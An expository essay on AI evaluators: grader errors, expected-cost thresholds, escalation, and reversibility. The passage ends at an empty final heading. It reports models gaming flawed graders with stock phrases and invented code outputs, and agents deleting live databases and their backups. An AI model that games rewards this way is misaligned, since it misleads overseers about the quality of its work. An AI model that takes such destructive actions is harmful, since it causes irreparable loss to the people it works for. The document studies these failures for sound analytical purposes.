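# How stakes, reversibility and late discovery of errors bear on delegating evaluation to AI

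## AI evaluators and the ways their errors cause harm

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges something, such as an answer, a proposed action, a research paper or another AI model. It usually accepts or rejects what it judges, though some evaluators give a score instead. Most of those discussed here are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A developer gives the model something to judge and instructions for judging it, a method engineers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The method has spread largely because it is fast and cheap. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that a person may need hours to read a book before judging a summary of it, while a model needs seconds.

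Whether people can safely hand over a judgment in this way depends partly on how often the evaluator errs and partly on the consequences of its errors, which vary greatly from one use to another.

### Three current uses

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators have become central to building language models. One reason is their role in reinforcement learning. The model in training writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle repeats with new questions, hundreds or thousands of times. The score, or reward, is the only information about quality that reaches the model. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the adjustment depends on how far an answer's score lies above or below the average for answers to the same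 question, so the model learns nothing when all of those answers get the same score.

The grader can be an ordinary program that compares a final answer with a key, or it can be another model. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, describes prompting a separate model to score the outputs of the one in training. For work that has no answer key, such as medical advice, the grader checks the answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the training software adds up the results into a reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different graders, and the choice of grader alone produced a substantial spread in final scores.

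A second use is approving an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Coding agents write and run software for a user, mostly inside a sandbox, an isolated workspace that contains their mistakes. When an agent asks to act outside the sandbox, an evaluator can approve or deny the request in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed this review. The evaluator approved 713 and denied 7.

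AI evaluators also review finished work. At Meta, a system called RADAR checks proposed code changes with fixed rules, a statistical risk score and a language-model reviewer. Some changes that pass every stage enter the company's software without a human reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports 535,290 changes reviewed and 331,720 merged. Engineers reverted the changes RADAR passed at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR is built to pass only changes that already look low-risk, so the comparison cannot show how its reviewer would do on changes that look riskier.

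In research review, AI has so far been used more to advise than to decide. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one AI review, for under a dollar per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reviews included no scores and replaced no human reviewer. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Several people at AAAI had the chance to catch a bad AI review before it did any harm, a protection that may be missing when RADAR gives a bad verdict.

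### False acceptance and false rejection

An evaluator that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance lets through something that should have been stopped, and a false rejection stops something that should have been let through. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured both with six language models reviewing short programs. When the models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs, against 3.7% when they gave a verdict alone. Farrag's figures also imply that the explaining reviewers caught nearly 99% of the buggy programs. Applied to 1,000 programs of which 100 are buggy, those rates give roughly these counts:

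| | Program is correct | Program is buggy |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | 847 | 1 (false acceptance) |
| **Evaluator rejects** | 53 (false rejections) | 99 |

The research literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings vary by field. In work on graders, a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward, so it is a false acceptance. In medical screening, a positive test means that something looks wrong with the patient, so a false positive is a false alarm.

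Evaluators differ in how often they reject correct work and how often they accept wrong work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Error rates measured on short programs also don't carry over to large ones. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to real open-source projects, each containing a bug that humans had later confirmed. The best reviewer named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for the leading model five months earlier. For bugs that human reviewers had missed before the change went in,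 the best reviewer's rate was 64.2%.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor summary of an evaluator's errors because it can be higher for a useless evaluator than for a useful one. The evaluator in the table is right 946 times in 1,000. If its error rates stayed the same on a project where only 10 programs in 10,000 are buggy, it would catch all or nearly all of the 10 and wrongly reject about 589 correct programs, for an accuracy of 94.1%. An evaluator that accepts every program would have an accuracy of 99.9% on the same project and miss every bug.

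When the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are bad, is low, an evaluator's accuracy figure depends almost entirely on the good cases. Google's teaching material for developers gives the example of a classifier that is right about 91 tumours in 100 but misses eight of the nine malignant ones. Always answering "benign" would score the same. The same problem appears in OpenAI's snapshot, where an evaluator that approved all 720 requests would have agreed with the real one 713 times. A high approval rate is therefore no evidence of safety, and Trębacz and colleagues tested for dangerous approvals separately, on cases constructed for the purpose.

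The expected number of false acceptances is the number of cases times the share that are bad times the false acceptance rate. Suppose an evaluator judges a million cases, one in a thousand is bad, and the false acceptance rate is 1%. It will accept about ten bad cases, and how serious that is depends on what those cases are.

### Random and systematic error

Two evaluators with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's error random when its probability may depend on whether the answer is actually right or wrong, but not on the question or anything else about the answer. Systematic errors do depend on these other features. For example, a grader might reject correct answers in an unusual format, or accept wrong ones that contain a certain word, and it will repeat the error whenever that kind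 of case comes up.

Repeating an evaluation reduces random error. If an evaluator errs at random on 20% of cases, the majority of five independent verdicts errs on about 6%. Repetition doesn't reduce systematic error, because the evaluator makes the same mistake each time. Huyen describes an experiment in which adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency as a judge from 65% to 77.5%, and repeats the experimenters' warning that a consistent judge may be consistently wrong. AI judges have well-known tendencies to favour their own answers, the first answer in a list, and longer answers. Polling different models helps less than one would hope, because they tend to err on the same cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading models are worth about two independent votes.

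In training, random error has a simple effect, at least in theory. Write *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − *r*, a wrong one with probability *a*, and the model learns from the gap between them:

*J* = 1 − *a* − *r*

For the language-model grader on MATH-500, *J* is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.5. If the grader's errors were random, about half the signal would survive, and a model trained on its grades would still improve, but more slowly. At *J* = 0 the model would learn nothing, and below zero it would get worse. Experiments fit this reasonably well. One model in Gupta and Joshi's survey reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, another model collapsed at 30%, which the formula does not predict. Results like the first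 support the optimism in the title of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), though that paper does not try to establish which errors lead to which outcomes.

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and deliberately added errors to the grader. Moderate random error mostly delayed learning. So did the systematic false rejections they tested, even extreme ones. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Systematic false acceptances did more harm. With a grader that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model began opening its answers with that word. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the grader had no added errors. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because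 the model had learned to write something that looked like Python code followed by an invented output, which earned full reward every time.

In this toy task with planted errors, a grader's overall error rate did not predict how much harm it did. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. Training makes the model produce more of whatever the grader accepts, so an error that is rare early in training can affect almost every answer later. The same thing happens with natural errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge that tended to favor stock opening phrases, in which 94% of the trained model's outputs were eventually just the words "Thought Process:".

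### What happens after a wrong verdict

An AI evaluator's error rate measures only how often its verdicts are wrong. The harm from an error also depends on its stakes, how reversible it is, how long it takes to detect, and how later feedback affects it. An invented case illustrates all four.

An online shop uses an AI to review its code. The AI approves a change with a bug that cuts off customers' delivery addresses after thirty characters whenever they edit their account. The shop's tests pass because they use short addresses. The bug corrupts 2,000 customer records a day.

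The stakes are how much is lost if the verdict is wrong. Here that means the cost of lost parcels, refunds and customers who leave, which averages $5 a record, or $10,000 for each day the bug runs.

A consequence is reversible if someone who knows of the error can undo it at acceptable cost in the time available. An engineer can remove the faulty code in minutes. The addresses are harder to restore, because the shop needs a backup made before the damage and keeps each backup for only 30 days.

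The detection delay is the time it takes to discover that a verdict was wrong. The bug doesn't cause a crash, and staff blame the returned parcels on customers' typing mistakes, so an engineer doesn't find the cause until day 42. By then the bug has spoiled 84,000 records, and no clean backup remains for the 24,000 it reached in the first 12 days. If it had been discovered after one week, it would have spoiled only 14,000 records, all of them repairable. If it had given no sign at all, it would have been a silent error, and the damage would have continued. Similar delays occur in AI development. OpenAI had already released several models when it discovered that graders had accidentally been scoring those models' hidden reasoning.

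Feedback is how later events affect the error. Returned parcels tend to correct it, because each one gives the shop a chance to find the cause. But if the shop trains the next version of its reviewer on past approved changes, the faulty change serves as an example of good code, and the new reviewer becomes more likely to approve others like it.

Something similar happened at OpenAI, though little was at stake. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward made a systematic error, scoring answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit spread to answers given without that personality, and was strengthened when some of the models' own outputs went into later training data. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025,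 but its next models mentioned goblins more often, and GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause.

In the shop's case, delay made the error irreversible, so the properties do affect one another. But none of them can be inferred from another, and people confuse stakes with reversibility especially easily. Suppose an evaluator approves an automatic email that greets forty customers by the wrong first name. The email can't be unsent, but it does almost no harm. Now suppose the evaluator approves a command that deletes the shop's whole order database a minute after a full backup. If left uncorrected, that error would ruin the company, but an engineer restores the data within the hour. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a model graded the harm in agents' sessions on a single scale, from 0 for a fully reversible action in the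 user's own workspace to 10 for company-wide, irreversible harm. Deleting rows from a production database counts as a 7. The scale has no obvious place for the email, and it is unclear how the backup should change the score for deleting the database.

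## Stakes and the accuracy they demand

A severity score like Anthropic's measures how bad an action could be. To reach a verdict, an evaluator also needs the probability that the action is bad, and decision theory has a standard way of combining the two.

### The expected-cost rule

Write *p* for the probability that an item is bad, *A* for the cost of a false acceptance and *R* for the cost of a false rejection, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Accepting the item has an expected cost of *pA*, because that verdict is wrong with probability *p*. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. So the evaluator should accept when

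*pA* < (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently *p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*)

The general principle, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it, is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the online shop loses $1,000 on average when its AI approves a bad code change, and wastes $10 of an engineer's time when the AI rejects a good one. The AI should then approve a change only if *p*, the probability that the change is bad, is below 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two errors cost the same. The AI should reject even a change that is 98% likely to be good, since approving it would cost $20 on average and rejecting it $9.80. An evaluator that uses the 0.0099 threshold may reject many good changes and score badly on accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally.

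### Escalation at a price

The evaluator often has a third choice, escalation, which means passing the case to a human or a more careful check. C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should do this in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Engineers call this choice the "reject option", where "reject" means declining to decide, not turning the item down.

If an engineer at the shop can check a change for $2 and always gets it right, the three choices have these expected costs:

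| Probability that the change is bad | Accept | Reject | Escalate | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1 | $9.99 | $2 | Accept |
| 0.01 | $10 | $9.90 | $2 | Escalate |
| 0.5 | $500 | $5 | $2 | Escalate |
| 0.9 | $900 | $1 | $2 | Reject |

Accepting costs less on average than escalating when 1,000*p* is less than 2, so the AI should accept when *p* is below 0.002. Rejecting costs less on average than escalating when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 2, so it should reject when *p* is above 0.8. It should escalate everything in between. If a check cost more than about $9.90, escalating would never be the cheapest option.

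In general, an evaluator should escalate when the chance that its verdict is wrong exceeds the price of review divided by the cost of the error. The highest chance of error at which it can accept is therefore inversely proportional to that cost. If review costs $2 and a bad change would cost $100,000, the AI could accept the change only if the chance that it was bad were below 0.00002. The rule does not count what the shop might gain by waiting for more information before an irreversible act.

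Real reviewers make mistakes that cost as much as the evaluator's. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the cost of those mistakes to the price of review. In the shop's case, if the engineer is right 99% of the time, the limit for acceptance hardly moves, but the AI should now reject a change when the probability that it is bad exceeds about 0.4, instead of 0.8. Escalating a change that is probably bad risks a $1,000 loss if the engineer approves it by mistake, while rejecting it risks only $10.

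The rule also needs good estimates of *p*, especially near the limits. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. Yu and colleagues' experiment illustrates the difficulty. They used a model that predicted from weather and river-flow data whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They set illustrative costs of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, so a prediction of "safe" needed review whenever its chance of being wrong exceeded 1%. They then trained a second model to estimate that chance. It ranked the first model's errors slightly better than the first model's own confidence did, but relying on it cost more, 0.567 units a day against 0.416, largely because it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The second model had learned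 from 1,195 past predictions, of which about 100 were wrong, and that is little data for distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk.

### How much evidence the rule demands

Testers can measure the share of an evaluator's accepted items that turn out to be bad, even though they can't observe *p* for a single item. If the evaluator accepts only items with *p* below 0.002, that share should be below 0.2%.

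If testers check *n* accepted items, chosen independently, and find none bad, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is very close to 3/*n* for large *n*. This bound is the error rate *e* at which the chance of finding no bad items, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, falls to 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 cases without an error. If the testers find one error, they need about 2,400 cases, and if they find two, about 3,150.

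A good evaluator can easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 0.1%, half the permitted level, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 cases without an error.

The number of test cases grows in proportion to the stakes. If a false acceptance cost $100,000 and review still cost $2, the shop would need 150,000 clean cases. If checking a test case costs as much as an ordinary review, the whole test costs about three times as much as one false acceptance, whatever the price of review. (The test needs 3*A*/*c* cases at *c* each, which comes to 3*A*.) That may be worth paying for an evaluator that will judge millions of items. But each item it accepts saves at most the price of one review, so it must accept at least as many real items as test items before the test pays for itself. An evaluator of rare, very high-stakes decisions may never accept that many. Much less testing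 is needed in what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much.

The bound also assumes independent cases. Testing 1,500 variations on fifty scenarios may provide little more evidence than testing fifty cases, because a systematic error recurs across all the variations of a scenario. Bad items may also be too rare to test whether the evaluator can catch them. If only one item in 1,000 is bad, an evaluator that accepts everything has the same 22% chance of a clean record over 1,500 items. It should pass under the expected-cost rule, since its 0.1% error rate is below the limit, but its record wouldn't show how it would perform if bad items became more common. Constructed bad items, like those Trębacz and colleagues used, avoid this problem, but real ones may differ from them.

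The answer key can be wrong too. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) sampled 240 answers from a well-known test of factual accuracy and had a person recheck those on which either of two AI judges disagreed with the key. Both judges disagreed with the key on 26 of the same answers, and the key was wrong on 24 of these. A key that is wrong on at least a tenth of the cases can't show whether an evaluator errs on fewer than one in 500.

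Even with a good answer key, testers may measure something other than what the evaluator will be used for. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. But using its scores to pick the best of the four answers captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

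Answer quality varied mostly between questions, since some questions got good answers from every model and others got poor ones. The judge picked up these differences, which raised the overall correlation but didn't help it choose among answers to the same question, where the correlation was 0.27. It also used only about twenty different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers it had to separate were tied. In a simpler test with two answers at a time, asking the judge directly which was better raised the share of the possible gain it achieved from 21% to 61%, so scoring each answer separately had hidden some of the information the judge could provide.

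### AI judges that escalate when unsure

Researchers have tried to show that an evaluator is reliable only on the cases where it is confident, because showing this for every case takes so much testing. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops this approach for AI judges that compare two answers. The user picks a target, such as 85% agreement with human verdicts, and the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. Jung and colleagues set the threshold using about 500 cases with human verdicts. They started with the strictest threshold and lowered it as long as an upper bound on the disagreement rate stayed under 15%. The bound works like the 3/*n* rule but allows for errors in the sample.

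An AI judge's stated confidence can't be taken at face value. On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time. Jung and colleagues tested whether it would reach 85% agreement if it abstained whenever its stated probability was below 85%, and it met that target in 0.1% of 1,000 trials. Their own method met the target in 91% of trials, close to the 90% they had designed for, while giving verdicts on 63% of the cases. It also saved money, because cheaper models judged first and sent only low-confidence cases to more expensive ones. The judges tended to abstain on cases where people disagreed.

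*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the approach to judging whether an answer is factually correct. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case for a human. Like the earlier method, this one assumes that later cases will resemble those used to set the thresholds. The guarantee holds for thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs of thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, so Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that corrects for this selection.

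Li and colleagues measured how much money escalation saves with current models. They used JEV, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each possible verdict and costs about 1/277 as much as GPT-6. JEV judged 1,610 pairs of answers, and GPT-6 then judged the 31% on which JEV's confidence was below 90%. Those pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. Together the two models were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair.

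These are useful savings at accuracy levels around 80% to 95%, but in the shop's example, 99.8% of accepted items must be good. Even if Jung and colleagues had found no errors in their 500 calibration cases, they could have concluded only that the error rate was below about 0.6%. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem either. JEV's verdict disagreed with the answer key in 2.2% of the 2,332 cases where its confidence was 100%, though some of those disagreements were probably due to errors in the key.

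Escalation also fails when the first judge is confidently wrong. Among cases where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, it erred on 7.9% when the worse of two answers was written in a more elaborate style, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. Passing more cases to another AI helps only if that AI makes different mistakes, and often it doesn't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Escalating to them gained at most 2.6 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

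### Inductive risk

The expected-cost rule needs someone to say what each error costs, and philosophers of science have long argued about whose job that is. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953, in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
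2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. Deciding how serious a mistake would be is a value judgment.
6. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

In Rudner's example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The fourth premise is the expected-cost rule in words, and few people would deny it.

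Richard Jeffrey attacked the first premise in 1956. In his view, scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without having to accept or reject it, and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. He added that a single hypothesis may bear on many decisions with very different consequences, so no one level of evidence could be right for all of them. Similarly, a bug that would do little harm in an internal tool could do a great deal in a payment system, and a reviewer that reports only *p* can serve both.

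Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.002 must accept the claim that it is 0.002, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting a further hypothesis about it. That seems right about the scientist's own state of mind, but it doesn't help anyone who has to rely on the number. Before the shop acts on a reported *p* of 0.002, it needs evidence that changes with such scores are bad only about one time in 500, and how much evidence it should ask for depends on the stakes.

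Heather Douglas argued instead, in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), that scientists take risks of this kind long before they have a probability to report. Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because some of the slides were borderline. Counting doubtful cases as tumours leads to more false alarms, and leaving them out leads to more missed dangers. Whoever reads the slides has to choose, and the choice affects every probability later calculated from them. AI evaluators inherit many such choices from the people who write their rubrics and label their training examples. If the labellers passed doubtful code as acceptable, a model that learned from them would give similar code a low *p*, and moving the threshold afterwards would not reveal why.

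### Scores and decisions

Jeffrey's division of labour suits an AI that returns a score better than it suited most scientists. Such an AI can report a probability for every item, and the people responsible can set the threshold and change it when the stakes change. An AI that returns only a decision doesn't strictly need to estimate *p*. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it only has to determine which side of the threshold an item falls on. But someone has to build that threshold in, and moving it may mean retraining the system or giving it new instructions.

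A language model may have a threshold for escalating that nobody chose. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with evidence of how accurate a prediction would be, and let them either act or escalate to a human. It estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The estimates ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for two models, with GPT-5-nano at 91%. By the expected-cost rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if an error is about twice as bad as a review, and 91% if it is about eleven times as bad. A user who swapped one of these two models for the other, both from the same company, would have changed the assumed stakes fivefold without being told.

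Stating the costs helps if the model also reasons about them. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review and gave it more room to reason, it chose correctly between acting and escalating in 87% of cases, up from 65%. A smaller model that they trained to work through the arithmetic chose correctly almost every time when they supplied the accuracy figure, even on a kind of task it had not seen in training. Without that figure, the model made up its own and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but estimating the chance of being wrong is still hard.

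A score is better than an accept-or-reject verdict when the same evaluator serves uses with different stakes, provided that someone has checked the scores near the thresholds that matter. This check takes the most work when errors would do great harm, but without it, a score of 0.002 is no safer to rely on than an unexplained "accept".

It also matters whose losses go into the rule. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the main example, the employer loses twice as much from a failure as the worker does. The worker can then reasonably delegate more and check less than the employer would want, without being lazy or misjudging the AI. The same could happen when a team sets an evaluator's threshold but other teams or the public bear most of the losses.

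### Grading scrutiny by consequence

Most organisations can't put a dollar figure on every error. Some use rough categories instead and require more scrutiny as the consequences get worse. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a scheme of this kind for teams that hand work to AI. A team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task before. A matrix then gives the most freedom the AI should have. These are some of its rows:

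| Task and track record | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | AI works within set limits, with periodic audits | Humans check a sample | Humans review everything |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Humans check a sample | Humans review everything | Humans review everything |
| Moderately defined and verifiable, emerging record | Humans review everything | AI only assists a person | No AI |
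| Poorly defined or hard to verify | AI only assists a person | AI only assists a person | No AI |

An AI gains freedom slowly, after three to eight work cycles without a critical error, and loses it immediately if one occurs. Any team member can revoke that freedom without asking permission.

The right-hand column departs from the expected-cost rule, which lets an evaluator decide alone however high the stakes are, as long as *p* is low enough. HAIF requires full human review of high-consequence tasks however good the track record. The 3/*n* bound partly justifies this. Suppose a team produces fifty items a cycle and checks a fifth of them, Bara's suggested starting rate. After eight clean cycles it has checked 80 items, which shows only that the error rate is below about 4%. That may be enough for the low-consequence tasks on which HAIF then lets the AI work within set limits, but it is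 far from enough for high-consequence ones. Bara describes HAIF's numbers as reasoned estimates, and the framework has had no field trial.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a related approach in draft guidance on AI models that drug companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question the model will help answer and the exact role it will play. It then assesses the model's risk by combining model influence (how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence) with decision consequence (how bad a wrong decision would be). The higher the risk, the more evidence the company should provide that the model is credible.

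In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which patients are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The decision is based only on the model, so the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high. In another example, a model checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A mistake could still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before release, which reduces the model's influence.

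HAIF does not rate influence separately, though influence explains much of the difference between the advisory AI reviews at the AAAI conference and RADAR's approvals at Meta. A developer who faces high stakes but cannot obtain 150,000 clean test cases can instead reduce the AI's influence by adding an independent check, so that a single wrong verdict from the AI is no longer enough to cause the loss.

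## Reversibility and irreparable errors

An independent check can stop a wrong verdict before it does harm. If nothing stops it, the harm depends on whether anyone can undo what the verdict allowed.

### What counts as undoing an error

A consequence of an error is reversible if people who know of the error can undo that consequence in time and at acceptable cost. An error is irreparable if no later action can undo its harm.

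Both definitions concern the consequences of a verdict. The verdict itself is usually easy to withdraw, but withdrawing approval of the online shop's faulty code would not bring back any customer's address.

Undoing a consequence means restoring the earlier state, or something close enough to it for the people affected, while compensation gives them something else. The shop can restore an address from a backup, but for a parcel that went to the wrong house it may only be able to offer money. A refund is enough if the parcel held a paperback, but not if it held a dead relative's letters. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedy is not enough. US courts draw a similar distinction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains that a court will not halt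 a project early in a lawsuit unless the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is likely otherwise, and that the Supreme Court has observed that money can seldom make up for an injury to the environment.

This affects how the expected-cost rule applies. If an error can be adequately compensated, its cost is the amount of compensation required. Otherwise, someone still has to choose a figure, but it only represents how bad the loss is, and paying it would not repair the loss.

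Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Sunstein argues that what matters is how much a reversal costs, since people can regrow even a lost forest. He adds that whether an act is reversible depends on how one describes it. Under a narrow enough description every act is irreversible, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Developers who instruct an evaluator to block "irreversible" actions therefore need to tell it which consequences they care about. For example, restoring a database from last night's backup is a complete reversal if only the customers' addresses matter, but a partial one if this morning's orders matter too.

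### Five test cases

A deleted database can be restored only if there is a recent, working backup that the same agent can't also delete, and the delete command doesn't show whether there is one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*,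 identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and reports that the agent also deleted the backups. These mistakes were made by agents, not evaluators, but an evaluator would have needed to know about the backups to judge the same commands correctly.

Nobody can reliably unsend an email, but its consequences may still be reversible. If the shop's AI approves a message that quotes the wrong price, a correction sent an hour later undoes most of the harm, provided customers read it before they order. But a correction can't restore a customer's privacy if the message shows their purchases to another customer.

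Publishing a secret may also be reversible. Suppose an evaluator approves a change to public code that contains a password. Deleting the page doesn't remove other people's copies, but the code's owner can change the password, which makes every copy useless. If the owner does this before anyone uses the old password, the error is completely reversed. This doesn't work for a leaked health record, because the owner can't change the patient's medical history.

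Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, is more like leaking the health record. Suppose an AI evaluator wrongly concludes that a new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and the developer relies on that verdict. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop further harm by shutting off access on the day it learns of the error. After an open release, it can take down its own download page and publish a safer version, but existing copies will still work and it can't make anyone switch.

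A series of steps can be irreversible even if each step alone is reversible. Suppose the shop's agent asks to delete the old backups to save money. The evaluator approves because the shop can make a new backup from the live database at any time. An hour later, the agent asks to delete the live database so it can rebuild it, and the evaluator approves because the shop can restore a database from a backup. Either step would have been reversible without the other, but together they destroy the data. An evaluator that judges each action by its type will miss this, so it has to check what the earlier approvals have left in place.

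People's reluctance to abandon work can also make a series of steps hard to reverse. Sunstein discusses an opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are less likely to abandon a project once they have built much of it. A team that has spent three months building on a change approved by an AI may keep it for the same reason.

In all five cases, someone has to notice the error while it can still be repaired. The shop could have repaired every corrupted address after one week, but by day 42 it had lost some for good, though the bug hadn't changed. Calling an action reversible is therefore partly a prediction that someone will notice an error in time, and an evaluator can seldom know whether that will happen when it gives its verdict.

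### Reversibility as a rule for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, treats reversibility as one of the main properties of a task. It defines reversibility as the degree to which the task's effects can be undone, and lists it separately from criticality, which is how bad a failure would be. In its examples, drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible, while sending the email, deleting the database and making a financial trade are not.

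In their scheme, an agent can hold standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and not critical. For high-stakes tasks, it gets permission only for the task at hand and may need a human's approval. The system can automatically give a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but it must stop at once or escalate to a human if the task is irreversible and highly critical. Irreversible tasks also call for stricter "liability firebreaks" in long chains of delegation. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

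Of these two options, only stopping can prevent an irreparable error. Accepting liability is a promise to compensate, which helps only if money can make up for the loss and the agent's owner can pay. The bond that the agent posts before starting has the same limit, and the client has only a fixed period to challenge the result. If the client discovers an error later, the agent's reputation suffers, but the client gets no money from the bond. Tomašev and colleagues don't report any tests of the scheme. In their examples, they sort actions by type, which is a reasonable first guess but would miss a backup that makes a deletion harmless.

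### The value of waiting

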